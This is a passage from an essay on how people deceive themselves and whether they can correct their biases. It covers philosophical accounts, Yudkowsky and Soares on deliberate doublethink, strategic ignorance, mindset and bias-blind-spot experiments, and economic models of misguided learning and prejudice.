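If people deceive themselves on purpose, as intentionalists think, they can avoid it by deciding not to. It is harder to see how people could avoid a bias they don't know they have. In *Taking Care*, DeWeese-Boyd (2007) describes the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that they usually can't. Levy thinks we guard against bias mainly when a question seems important and we have some doubt about the answer. People who have successfully deceived themselves have no doubt, so they see no need for care and can't tell which of their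 beliefs to check. Levy concludes that we should stop automatically blaming people for self-deception. If he is right that they can't tell which beliefs to check, they will also rarely correct themselves.

DeWeese-Boyd tests this on Clifford's shipowner, who talked himself out of his doubts about an old ship before she sank. DeWeese-Boyd imagines an owner who never had any doubts. This owner knows the ship's age and history of repairs, but he so dislikes the thought of paying for a needless overhaul that he never questions her safety. DeWeese-Boyd argues that he could still have taken care. If he had thought a wreck would ruin or damn him, he might have judged the evidence fairly, much as Josh did after he changed jobs. DeWeese-Boyd concludes that the owner was capable of responding to good reasons.

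It does show that the man's judgement varies with what he thinks is at stake, but not that he could have adjusted it himself, because he didn't know it needed adjusting. DeWeese-Boyd gives a better argument in a footnote. After entering his students' grades, he checks them again even if he is certain they are right, because he has learned from experience to do so. So people can check a belief without doubting it. The shipowner could have had every old ship inspected before it sailed, however sure he felt about this one.

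Mele also thinks people have some control over how their emotions and desires affect their beliefs, and he leaves it to psychologists to determine how much. Annette Barnes makes a similarly modest claim, that self-deceivers can resist their biases "with effort, in some circumstances". She criticises them for lacking courage only where courage would not be extremely difficult or require great sacrifice.

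Nelkin argues that control is easier to explain if we are more exact about the desire involved. She describes Otis, who likes to have an answer to every question. Someone asks him whether the 1991 Braves would have beaten the 1999 Yankees, and he picks out statistics that let him say yes. His desire has biased him, but Nelkin doesn't think he has deceived himself, because he had no desire to believe that the Braves in particular would have won. In her view, self-deceivers want to believe what they end up believing. A person who noticed such a desire would see at once that her belief satisfied it, and would know what to watch for. But if a husband's wish for a closer marriage somehow led him to believe that his wife was having an affair, he could hardly be expected to guard against that.

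She adds that even if the bias itself doesn't respond to reasons, the person may. He can start a competing process, such as a deliberate search for evidence on the other side. He may also have had a chance to take precautions earlier, when he knew he was likely to be biased. Rex, for example, knew how much he wanted his paper to be good before he opened the referees' reports, and he could have resolved to form no opinion of the reports for a week.

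Levy's argument therefore holds best for someone who is already deceived and took no precautions beforehand, since that person has little reason to single out the false belief. People who want to control their biases have to rely mostly on rules they made in advance, or on habits they follow whether or not they feel doubt.

### How people leave self-deception

After a conference talk in 2015, a student asked the philosopher Martina Orlandi how people get out of self-deception. She had no answer and found that other philosophers had barely discussed the question. In her thesis, *Undeceiving Ourselves* (2020), she calls the process "self-undeception" and argues that any account of it depends on what one thinks self-deception is.

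Orlandi associates accounts like Mele's with a route she calls affective tipping, in which a change in someone's feelings leads them to give up the belief. On accounts like Gendler's, people stop pretending when other incentives outweigh their reasons for pretending. Orlandi thinks both routes have limits. She wants to describe a way out of self-deception that people reach through self-reflection and that leaves them better able to form beliefs in future. Josh's new job, for example, may make him fair-minded about chocolate, but he needn't have learned anything about his own reasoning, and he could be just as biased about where his coffee comes from.

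On Orlandi's own account, a self-deceived person holds a belief that conflicts with standards of evidence she still accepts. She can therefore reflect on the conflict and give up the belief because it fails her own standards. The prophet Nathan helped King David do something similar. If Orlandi is right, Rex already knows how to assess an argument and only has to assess his own paper as he would a stranger's. But someone who had lowered her standards to protect a belief would find no conflict to reflect on, so she could not correct herself this way.

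### Where correction can start

These accounts suggest that three things make unintended self-deception possible, or at least much easier: ambiguous evidence, a mistake that seems unlikely to do much harm, and misplaced trust in one's own reasoning.

Rex could dismiss the referees because their criticisms concerned complex points that a reader might have misunderstood. If they had shown that he had added a column of figures wrongly, he would have found it much harder to blame them. So one place to start is to look for a criticism that leaves little room for interpretation. This helps less with beliefs about one's character, where such criticisms are rare.

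Changing the consequences of a mistake can help even when the evidence stays the same. Clifford's shipowner stood to collect his insurance money whether or not he had judged the ship correctly, and he might have inspected it more carefully if he had been sailing on it himself. But higher stakes can also make the truth more painful. If Ellen's biology marks decided whether she could go to medical school, a false belief about them would do her more harm, but finding out that she was failing would also hurt more. Her bias would shrink only if the harm of the false belief grew more than the pain of the truth. If that harm grew too much, she might start underrating herself instead.

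Misplaced trust in one's own reasoning is the hardest of the three for a person to correct in herself. She can get around it with a routine that she follows whether or not she has doubts, as DeWeese-Boyd does with his grades. But he adopted his routine because he remembered needing it before, and someone who explains away each of her past mistakes has no such memory to learn from.

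## Whether an agent can choose when to be biased

Yudkowsky's *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* argues that there is no such thing as "second-order rationality", the ability to choose rationally when to be rational. This ability would let people keep helpful errors, such as an inflated self-opinion that may help a writer start a book, and get rid of harmful ones, such as the overconfidence of the shipowner in Clifford's example, whose passengers drowned because he trusted his ship too much.

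### The argument against second-order rationality

Yudkowsky's example is a driver who overrates his skill. He stays calm where others worry, and he doesn't wear a seat belt. This may go well for a day or for years, until he crashes and is paralysed or killed. Whether the calm was worth having depends on how likely the crash was, and he can't judge that unless he knows how well he really drives.

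Yudkowsky argues that to choose a bias well, a person has to know what it will do to him, which requires an accurate view of whatever the bias would distort. But once he has that view, he no longer has the bias. To get it back, he would have to forget what he had learned, and then forget that he had forgotten it. His only other option is to stay biased without finding out what the bias will do, which Yudkowsky calls a blind leap.

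Some invented figures show how much the driver's ignorance matters. Suppose freedom from worry is worth 1 unit a day to him, or 365 a year. A serious crash would lose him 100,000 units, and overconfidence raises the chance of one by half. If he is a good driver with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, overconfidence adds 1 in 2,000, an average loss of 50 units a year, which leaves him 315 ahead. If he is a bad driver with a yearly risk of 2 in 100, it adds 1 in 100, an average loss of 1,000, which leaves him 635 behind. He therefore needs to know which sort of driver he is, but he is sure he is a good one. A bad driver who does this sum will decide to stay overconfident, because the bias has already distorted the figures he uses.

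Still, two steps in the argument are doubtful. People who buy insurance choose sensibly without knowing whether their house will burn down, so perhaps the driver needs only a fair estimate of the odds. An accurate view also may not remove a bias permanently. The official who forged her own diary knew the truth when she set out to forget it. Yudkowsky is surely right that nobody can believe the sky is green just by deciding to, but people have slower ways of changing their own beliefs.

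### Believing that one has deceived oneself

Yudkowsky also thinks people who claim to have deliberately deceived themselves may be wrong about themselves. In *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself* (2009) he describes talking with a highly intelligent woman who was nominally an Orthodox Jew. At school she had thought she was an atheist, but she decided to act as if she believed in God and said she had gradually come to believe. However, she always said "I believe in God" and never that there was a God. When he asked why she was religious, she spoke only about the benefits of believing. She agreed that someone who just wanted the truth would not even think of God as a hypothesis. Yudkowsky concluded that she didn't believe in God but believed she had talked herself into it.

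She also told him that she believed people were nicer than they really are. He recounts in *Belief in Self-Deception* that he asked whether people constantly surprised her by being less nice than she expected, and that a long silence followed. Someone who expected too much of others would often be disappointed, so he inferred that her expectations were about right and that her false belief was about her own mind. Funkhouser and Fernández describe Ellen in much the same way.

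If Yudkowsky is right, the woman can still correct her mistakes about other people, since she goes by what she actually expects of them. She would find it harder to discover what is making her feel better. Yudkowsky suggests she gets a placebo benefit, because she expects self-deception to help her and thinks she has achieved it. This might explain why some people sincerely report that deliberate self-deception works.

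But the evidence is one conversation, reported by a man who was arguing against her religion. Many believers say "I believe in God" without meaning anything so complicated, and a long silence has many possible causes. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would have to compare the beliefs people say they have made themselves hold with the predictions they make or the bets they are willing to take.

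Yudkowsky later qualified his claim that nobody can believe something at will. In *Don’t Believe You’ll Self-Deceive* he admitted that he had partly hoped to make it true, since people who think they can't fool themselves may be less likely to do so. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be deceiving himself about his own immunity. Yudkowsky answered that he had ruled out only deliberate self-deception. Hanson thought this ruled out very little, because people's actions are deliberate to different degrees. Another reader objected that anyone who took Yudkowsky's advice would stop looking for cases in which they had fooled themselves. This objection seems to me the most serious, because believing "I can't fool myself" would help to protect all of a person's other favourable beliefs about themselves.

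Yudkowsky accepts beliefs that come true because someone holds them. Suppose a runner has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a race if she expects to finish, and a 40 per cent chance if she doubts it. Once she believes she will probably finish, she is right. Some of what people call positive thinking may work this way, without requiring bias.

### Choosing not to know

A person can sometimes work out in advance that she would do better not to learn something. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study someone who consumes a good that may harm her later and who can find out for free how harmful it is. She gives too much weight to the present and can't bind herself to a plan. If she were frightened enough of cigarettes not to smoke, she might stop reading about the risks, because learning that they were smaller than she feared could lead her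 to smoke too much. Carrillo and Mariotti call this strategic ignorance and show that, whenever it occurs in equilibrium in their model, she is better off at every stage than she would be if she learned everything.

The same reasoning applies to Bénabou and Tirole's impatient writer. Her book still takes 40 in effort and brings 100 if it succeeds, and she won't start unless she thinks its chance of success is above 0.67. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and an editor offers to tell her which. If she declines, she puts it at 0.7 and starts, and gains 70 − 40 = 30 on average. If she accepts, half the time she hears 0.9, starts, and gains 50. The other half she hears 0.5 and gives up a book worth writing, so she gains nothing. Her average gain is then 25, so the free information leaves her 5 worse off.

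She hasn't deceived herself, because 0.7 is the right estimate for someone who knows what she knows. Of 100 writers in her position, about 70 would succeed. She knows that she has turned down an opinion and could explain why to a friend. If she overheard the editor's verdict, she would believe it.

So people can judge whether they would be better off knowing a fact without already knowing it. But they need reasonably accurate odds to do so, which partly restores Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the writer overestimates both chances by 0.2, so that they are really 0.7 and 0.1. By her estimate, ignorance is still better by 5. In fact, ignorance would bring her nothing on average, while asking the editor would bring her 15, because she would write the better book and drop the weaker one.

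Even with fair odds, ignorance can be a mistake. If the chances were 0.99 and 0.35, she would gain 27 on average by starting without asking, but 29.5 by asking, because the bad news would now stop her from writing a book she ought to abandon.

People can also use ignorance as an excuse. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 per cent of people ignored free information about calories, and at-risk participants ate significantly more calories as a result. The researchers' explanation is that people avoid such information so they can indulge now without guilt. The writer's ignorance helps her carry out a plan she made in advance, while the diner's helps her ignore her future interests. Both might say they are happier not knowing. One way for the diner to tell the difference is to ask herself, when she isn't hungry, whether she would want to see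 the calories for a meal next month. If she would, she is probably making an excuse when she avoids them now.

The writer can't use the same method to give herself a false belief. Suppose she asks the editor to tell her that the chance is 0.9 whatever he thinks. She knows what she asked for, so his answer gives her no information and she still puts the chance at 0.7. The arrangement could raise her confidence above 0.7 only if she forgot about it. Strategic ignorance works even when a person knows what she is doing, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to it, but for the same reason it isn't full self-deception.

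### Confining a bias to certain times

A bias might also come and go, as Elga's inflated opinion of himself did. In his office he had the accurate view that Yudkowsky thinks would remove the bias, but by dinner he had lost that view.

Elga was troubled by this because he accepts a rule that people shouldn't hold beliefs that go against what they reasonably think their evidence supports. He had criticised his friend Daria for breaking it by keeping her belief in astrology. One excuse he considered was that people only seem to overrate themselves because they use different standards, so that cautious drivers prize caution and fast drivers prize decisiveness. That explains some of the findings, but people also overestimate how quickly they will recover from an illness, where the standard is the same for everyone. He also couldn't claim that academics were an exception, because in one survey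 94 per cent of college professors said their work was above average.

Elga's eventual defence is that he breaks the rule only when he isn't thinking about it. If someone interrupted a lecture he thought was going brilliantly and made him consider the research, he would admit that the lecture was probably going less well than he had thought. Daria, by contrast, would keep her belief however long she considered the studies against astrology. Elga concedes that his arrangement isn't perfectly reasonable, but he never goes on breaking the rule after noticing that he is breaking it.

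Experiments suggest that people's illusions shrink at certain times. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, asked how people who explain away criticism ever learn from it. They thought the answer might lie in the difference between making a decision and carrying it out. According to Gollwitzer and Keller's *Mindset Theory* (2016), people in a deliberative mindset weigh pros and cons equally and judge their chances realistically. In an implemental mindset, they plan when, where and how to act, and become more optimistic and less open to other information.

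In one experiment, Taylor and Gollwitzer asked some students to weigh up an unresolved personal problem, such as whether to go to graduate school, and others to plan the steps of a project they had already decided on. A third group did neither. All of them then compared themselves with the average student of their age and sex on 21 qualities, including cheerfulness and academic ability. A total score of 84 meant average. They also rated their own and the average student's chances of four misfortunes that people think they can control, such as divorce and a drinking problem. A score of zero meant they thought their risk was the same as other people's, and a higher score meant they thought their own risk was lower.

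| Group | Self-rating (84 is average) | Sense of being safer than others |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a decision | 95.9 | 3.4 |
| Neither task | 102.9 | 3.1 |
| Planning a project | 111.9 | 8.3 |

Students weighing a decision still thought they were better than average, but by 12 points, compared with 28 for those making plans and 19 for those who did neither task. The comparison between the two tasks is more reliable, because the group that did neither was not randomly assigned and filled in the questionnaires together in a classroom.

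The results for risk are less encouraging. Planning made students feel much safer, but weighing a decision didn't make them feel any less safe than students who had done neither task. The pattern was the same in an earlier experiment that included car accidents among the misfortunes. So deliberating might make Yudkowsky's driver a little more modest about his abilities without making him feel any less safe on the road.

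Taylor and Gollwitzer suggest that people can control how realistic they are by choosing to deliberate or to plan. The effect seems to extend beyond the problem or project being considered, since the students' self-ratings were unrelated to either. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) also report that both mindsets carry over to unrelated tasks. Later results are not entirely consistent. In the first study in *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, which had 151 participants, those in an implemental mindset expected to achieve their goals sooner than those in a deliberative one. A second study, with 78 participants, only partly reproduced the effect.

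If the effect is real, it allows something close to second-order rationality. The writer could decide whether her book was worth writing while she was fairly realistic, and then start planning it, which would raise her confidence without her having to forget anything on purpose. But she would be least realistic while she was writing, when she might need to notice that the book was failing.

### Deliberate doublethink

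Nate Soares went further in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), an essay he also posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. He argued that people can't directly control their motivation, and that a belief they know to be wrong sometimes gives them energy they couldn't otherwise find. His solution was to keep such beliefs in mental compartments. One such belief was that his willpower never ran out. He knew this was false, but when he felt tired while studying he told himself it was true, and he often found he could go on. He called this a "local" belief, as opposed to the "global" beliefs he held all the time, and he advised readers to check their local beliefs regularly against their global ones.

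By the working definition, this is hardly self-deception, because Soares says he doesn't believe what is in the compartments and only acts as if he does. He is like a tired runner who tells herself the finish is round the next corner. She could still use what she knows about the distance if she had to decide whether to call for help.

He also described a riskier technique, which he didn't recommend to others. He had made himself feel that dangerous artificial intelligence would arrive within about 15 years, though he actually considered the timing far less certain. The feeling was always present and guided him whenever he wasn't paying attention. He was confident he could get rid of it if he needed to, but that confidence is itself a favourable belief about himself, and he offered little evidence for it.

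Anna Salamon had defended the opposite view in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*. She argued that breaking down the barriers between parts of the mind helps people achieve their goals as well as form accurate beliefs. One reason to agree with her is that people who have decided not to examine certain beliefs can't investigate every time something seems wrong. They have to choose which of these moments to ignore before they know what caused them.

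Soares has since disowned his essay and now says that people can get all the benefits he described without compromising their beliefs. He had reported that the techniques worked for him, and his change of mind doesn't show that they failed. But if people can get the same benefits honestly, they have no reason to risk using the techniques.

### What prompts a second look

Elga, Soares and the writer all depend on something prompting them to return to an accurate view when it matters, and the bias may affect that too. Elga would reassess his lecture if someone interrupted him, but while he thinks it is going well he has no reason to interrupt himself. He suspects that the mechanisms that push the research to the back of his mind are the same ones that produced his inflated opinion. If so, he is least likely to reconsider that opinion when it is most inflated.

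An interruption may not be enough either, because people who have made up their minds may hardly reconsider even when asked to. In another of their experiments, Taylor and Gollwitzer asked 80 male students in Munich to reflect on a personal matter and then write down their thoughts. Those who were still undecided reported an average of 1.65 thoughts about the advantages of going ahead and 1.85 about the disadvantages. Others had decided on a project but not started it. Asked whether they had made the right choice, they reported 1.20 thoughts about advantages and only 0.24 about disadvantages. Students who had already started were also asked to reconsider, and they reported even fewer of both, at 0.62 and 0.14.

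Perhaps some of them had weighed the disadvantages properly before deciding and saw no need to do it again. That would be reasonable if nothing had changed, but it would keep them from noticing any change.

People also exempt themselves after learning about the bias, as they did in an experiment that Elga cites. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and were asked how they would score on the most accurate measures available. Only 24 per cent of the 79 said they had been too generous to themselves, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest.

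Some of these students really were better than average. Pronin and colleagues allow for this by assuming that about half of the 91, or 46, could be. On that assumption, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong, but only 19 admitted to any bias. At least 14 students overrated themselves and denied it immediately after reading a description of the mistake. Elga expects that he would lower his opinion of himself in this situation, and he may be right, but most of these students didn't lower theirs.

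People seem to notice the same fault more easily in others. In a further study, pairs of students took what they thought was a test of social intelligence. The researchers gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid than the other did. The researchers asked these 30 students how much each person's score had influenced his or her opinion of the test. On average, they rated the influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves. Most of the difference came from students with high scores, as those with low scores saw almost as much bias in themselves as in their partners.

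One explanation for this blind spot is that people check themselves for bias by introspection (Pronin, 2007). Bias mostly works unconsciously, so they find nothing and conclude that they have been fair. Soares's audits would have the same weakness if he relied on introspection alone. He could list the false beliefs he had adopted on purpose, but not those he had acquired without noticing.

People do admit some failings. In one of Pronin and colleagues' surveys, students thought they were less prone than their classmates to a set of eight biases, but no less prone to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take. The researchers think this is because people eventually notice these failings. Someone who promised a manuscript for September and is still writing it in November can't easily miss the delay. Even so, the researchers say that, in their experience,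 recognising that they have underestimated how long a job will take doesn't stop people from doing it again.

DeWeese-Boyd's habit of rechecking grades he is sure of can catch many mistakes that he would never suspect. Suppose a lecturer gives 100 lectures and 40 go badly, but a bad lecture feels bad to him only one time in ten. If he reviews only the lectures that feel bad, he will find about 4 of the 40. If he instead reviews 25 lectures chosen at random beforehand, he can expect to find 10. He will also learn that about 40 per cent of his lectures go badly, which he could not have worked out from his doubts. This assumes that he reviews the lectures fairly. The students in Munich suggest that he may not, so he would do well to write down in advance what would count as a bad lecture.

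A routine would also help Yudkowsky's driver. If he wears a seat belt on every journey, his opinion of himself no longer affects that decision, but it will still affect how fast he takes a bend, which he has to judge at the time.

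## How one protected belief distorts others

A manager who overestimates her ability may blame her assistant when her team's results keep disappointing her, because she never considers that she might be the cause. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) presents an economic model of what such a person learns as the results come in. In the model, she can notice every disappointment, reason correctly about it, change what she does in response, and still end up worse off than if she had learned nothing.

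This is misguided learning, in which a fixed false belief about themselves makes people misread their results and move away from the truth. The manager follows the rules of evidence throughout, although Yudkowsky thought that people who protect a false belief eventually have to reject those rules.

### How the model works

In the model, the team's average output is a + φ − L(e − φ), where a is the manager's ability and φ (phi) is a condition outside her control that she can't observe directly, in this example her assistant's reliability. She chooses e, the amount of freedom she gives him. A more reliable assistant should have more freedom, and both are measured on the same scale, so the best choice is to make e equal to φ. L is the output lost when she gives him too much or too little freedom. It is zero when e equals φ and grows with the gap in either direction. Each week's output also varies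 randomly around the average.

The manager's true ability is A, but she is certain it is a higher value, ã. Her first estimate of her assistant may be fair. She revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, and each week she gives him the amount of freedom that seems best. She sees the team's output but not how much she has lost by giving him too much or too little freedom. No result can change her mind about her own ability, so if output is lower than she expected, she can only conclude that her assistant is less reliable than she thought.

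She stops revising when she reaches a stable belief about φ, one that leads her to act in a way that produces, on average, the output she expects. A stable belief doesn't have to be true. Under any other belief, the results keep surprising her, so she keeps revising. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, her belief will almost certainly settle at the stable one.

### A worked case

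Suppose the manager's true ability and her assistant's true reliability are both 0, and each unit of mismatch between his freedom and his reliability lowers output by half a unit, so L(x) = 0.5|x|. She should give him a freedom of 0, and output would average 0, but she is certain that her ability is 1.

If company rules fix his freedom at 0, she expects an average output of 1 and gets 0. To explain this, she lowers her estimate of him to about −0.67. An assistant that unreliable would reduce output by 0.67 directly and by another 0.33 because he had too much freedom, for a total of 1. She is now unfair to him, but she can't act on her opinion, so it doesn't reduce the team's output. It also makes her predictions of output accurate.

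If she can choose how much freedom he has, she reduces it to −0.67. Since he was reliable all along, this lowers output, which she takes as further evidence against him. The table shows her successive decisions, assuming for simplicity that she keeps to each one long enough to learn its average result.

| Freedom she gives him | Output she expects | Output she gets | Her new estimate of him |
|---|---|---|---|
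| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Her estimate of how good her assistant is approaches −2. At that estimate, she expects an output of −1 and gets it. She now loses 1 unit in every period, although her assistant is exactly as good as she first thought.

The manager attempts all four steps of error correction, but she finds the wrong cause, so the last two steps do damage. If she had ignored the results, as Ellen ignores her biology marks, she would have kept giving her assistant the right amount of freedom.

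Heidhues and colleagues compare their model to what the management researchers Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager who is disappointed in a subordinate supervises him more closely and gives him duller work. The subordinate loses motivation and does worse, so the manager tightens her control again. The syndrome only illustrates the model and differs from it in one respect, since the subordinate does get worse, while the assistant in the model never changes.

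### Higher stakes and low confidence

If each unit of mismatch reduces output by 0.9 instead of 0.5, the manager's estimate of her assistant falls to −10 and she loses 9 units of output in every period. Each time she lowers her estimate by 1, she expects 1 unit less output, but she also gives him 1 unit less freedom, which reduces actual output by 0.5 in the original case. The gap between expected and actual output therefore closes by only 0.5. The gap was 1 to begin with, so her estimate has to fall by 2 to close it. When mismatch reduces output by 0.9, the gap closes by only 0.1 each time, so her estimate has to fall by 10.

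Heidhues and colleagues prove more generally that a person ends up further from the truth the more she loses by acting wrongly. Josh, the chocolate lover, became fairer when he had more to lose from a mistake about his favourite brand. Higher stakes can't help the manager this way, because she already weighs her evidence correctly. They only increase the harm she does by acting on a false assumption. But if company rules still fixed her assistant's freedom at 0, raising the loss from a mismatch to 0.9 would make her estimate of him slightly less wrong, at −0.53 instead of −0.67.

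Now suppose she underrates herself and is certain that her ability is −1. With freedom at 0, she expects an output of −1 and gets 0, so she decides her assistant is excellent and raises her estimate of him to 2. She then sets his freedom at 2, which is too high. Output falls to −1 when she expected 1, and she lowers her estimate to 0.67, where it stays. From then on she loses only 0.33 each period.

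The difference is in how each manager interprets the harm she causes. When the overconfident one lowers output by controlling her assistant too tightly, she takes the bad results as confirmation that he is unreliable. When the underconfident one lowers output by trusting him too much, she learns from the bad results that he isn't as good as she thought. Heidhues and colleagues show that, with an output formula of this kind, an underconfident person's loss never exceeds the amount by which she underrates herself, while an overconfident person's loss can be many times the amount by which she overrates herself.

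Bénabou and Tirole's argument for confidence mostly assumes that ability and effort reinforce each other. Heidhues and colleagues consider a case where output is (a + e)φ minus the cost of effort, with a as ability, e as effort and φ as the return on effort. Suppose Ellen did read her marks and found them lower than she expected. If she were certain of her talent, she might decide that the school doesn't reward work, and study less. Her marks would then fall further, which would seem to confirm her conclusion. Her talent doesn't affect how much work is worth doing in this case, so overrating it gives her no extra reason to work and misleads her about the return. Heidhues and colleagues expect the same result when ability and effort reinforce each other only weakly.

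### Why her own checks don't reveal the mistake

After the manager's estimate has settled at −2, she could compare her predictions with years of results and find nothing wrong. She predicts an average of −1 and gets it, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that even the random variation around the average is what she would expect. The true explanation, that she and her assistant are both at 0 and she is giving him far too little freedom, also implies an average of −1, so she can't learn which explanation is right from more results of the same kind.

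She could find out by giving her assistant a freedom of 0 for a few months. She would expect an output of 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, but she would get 0. She has no reason to try this, because she thinks it would double her losses. She might prefer to tighten her control further, to −3, but she would learn nothing from it, because both explanations predict an output of −1.5.

Heidhues and colleagues note that a person who had to alternate between two actions on dates fixed in advance would get results that didn't fit her beliefs. So the manager might do well to set a rule, before she forms an opinion of anyone, that every new assistant gets a month of greater freedom each year. Even then, the rule would help only if she could be brought to doubt her own ability. If she were certain of it, she would look for another explanation, such as that the assistant had improved that month.

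### When the distortion does no harm

Suppose output depends only on how hard the manager works and on the team's total ability, a + φ, where a is her ability and φ is her assistant's. She thinks she contributes 1 and he contributes −1. Her low opinion of him cancels her high opinion of herself, so her estimate of the total, 0, is correct and she works exactly as hard as she should. Heidhues and colleagues show that people with false beliefs about their ability are sure to end up acting correctly only when ability and the outside condition affect output through a single combined quantity like this one.

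This result is surprising because being unable to tell two causes apart usually makes learning harder. Here it protects her, since none of her decisions depend on which of them is the better worker. But if she later has to decide how much of the work to delegate to her assistant, she will delegate too little. The best amount to delegate rises with his ability and falls with hers, so overrating herself and underrating him both lead her to keep too much of the work.

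Misguided learning makes someone who overrates her ability worse off when the best action depends on ability and the outside condition in opposite ways, as in delegation. It also makes her worse off when the best action depends much less on ability than on the condition, as when she decides how much freedom to give her assistant. Heidhues and colleagues think this second kind of decision is common when someone adjusts a policy to circumstances. For example, a politician who overrates his party's competence may see persistent drug crime as a sign that the country needs harsher laws, and then see any increase in crime under those laws as a sign that they were not harsh enough.

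### Prejudice

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2019), in *Overconfidence and Prejudice*, ask what happens when a person who overrates himself can blame discrimination. Suppose a man's recognition at work is the sum of his merit, any advantage his group has, and chance. His true merit is 0 and nobody discriminates for or against his group, but he is certain his merit is 1. He also sees some direct, unbiased evidence about discrimination, such as news reports.

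A handicap of 1 for his group would best explain his disappointing career, while the direct evidence best fits no handicap. If both kinds of evidence are equally noisy, by Bayes' rule he estimates a handicap of 0.5. He then concludes that other members of his group whose recognition is 0 must have a merit of 0.5, since they earned that recognition despite the handicap. He infers that members of a rival group with the same recognition had help, so he puts their merit at −0.5. He began with a false belief only about himself, and he now has false beliefs about discrimination and about everyone in both groups.

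Giving him more accurate information about himself makes this worse. If recognition tracks merit more closely, with a quarter of its previous random variance, he can blame less of his disappointment on bad luck, so the handicap he believes in rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the direct evidence about discrimination becomes more precise by the same factor instead, the handicap he believes in falls to 0.2.

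Correcting one false belief can strengthen another. Suppose a man belongs to two groups and has equally good evidence about how society treats each of them. He will believe that each group faces a handicap of about 0.33. If someone then proves to him that one group suffers no discrimination, he will raise the handicap he sees for the other to 0.5, though his false beliefs will add up to less than before. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of a white man who learns that employers don't discriminate against men and becomes more convinced that they discriminate against whites.

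In the simplest version of the model, a man who never thinks in terms of groups judges everyone else accurately, no matter how much he overrates himself. A protected belief therefore distorts the beliefs that could help explain a person's disappointments, but it needn't affect the rest. The distortion spreads less widely than Clifford feared, but it still leads the person to misjudge others who have done nothing to deserve it.

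In a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), telling a person who overrates himself about another group's achievements doesn't reduce his prejudice, but telling him about the economic or social forces that affect the group can. Personal contact with its members reduces his prejudice more than it would if he judged himself accurately. In a 2019 draft of the paper, they wrote that they knew of no direct test of whether people who overrate themselves more are also more prejudiced. Other economists explain prejudice without overconfidence, for example by the hostile stories that politicians spread about minorities.

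### Experiments

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested the original model more directly. In Bonn, 171 men took an intelligence test and, a week later, estimated how they had ranked. Each then had four tries to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After a guess, he saw a score that was higher if he had done well on the intelligence test, if the hidden number was high, and if his guess was close to it. He also had tables showing which combinations of rank and hidden number would produce each score. The researchers advised everyone to guess 0 first.

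A man who overestimated his rank by 10 percentage points would find his first score disappointing. If he never doubted his rank, he would underestimate the hidden number by about 2, and over further guesses his error would grow to between 5 and 6.

In half the rounds, each guess produced a new score. In the other half, later scores depended only on the first guess, so a man couldn't mislead himself further by acting on his mistake. The table shows how far the average guess was above or below the hidden number.

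| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new score each time | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, score from first guess only | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Underconfident, new score each time | +3.1 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Underconfident, score from first guess only | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.1 |

New information increased the errors of the 79 overconfident men and reduced those of the 79 underconfident men, as the model predicts. Men who overrated themselves more ended up further from the hidden number. But the overconfident men's errors were about 40 per cent smaller than they would have been if the men had never changed their opinion of themselves.

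Götte and Kozakiewicz also ran the experiment with 155 men whose scores depended on a stranger's rank instead of their own. Men who had overrated the stranger made the same kind of mistake, but on average their last guess was 1.1 closer to the hidden number. So a false assumption can mislead people even when their pride isn't involved, though pride makes their errors larger.

Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, gave people much more time to learn. In his online experiment, 128 participants took a reasoning test and then decided how much to invest, from 0 to 100, in a project of unknown quality. The best investment equaled the project's quality, and profits also depended on the participant's test rank. Over 1,000 periods, participants saw how often their profits had beaten a target. A report told them what these results implied about the project for each rank they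 might have, so the main way they could go wrong was by being wrong about their rank.

A third of the participants, 42 people, were certain that they ranked higher than they did. By the end they were investing about 10 points too little, while the others were investing about the right amount. Özyılmaz had given some participants results from their own investments and others results from a fixed investment of 100. For someone with a rank score of 20 who is sure it is 60, and whose project has a quality of 50, the theory predicts an investment of about 27 in the first case and 38 in the second. But the two overconfident groups finished at nearly the same level, so Özyılmaz didn't find the predicted vicious circle.

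Each group had only about 20 overconfident people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Halfway through, those who saw the results of their own investments were about 8 points further from the best investment, though this could have been chance. Özyılmaz suggests the gap closed because these participants were also learning more about their own ability. That would explain why the vicious circle appeared over four guesses in Bonn and not after 1,000 periods in this study, but his evidence that they learned more is weak.

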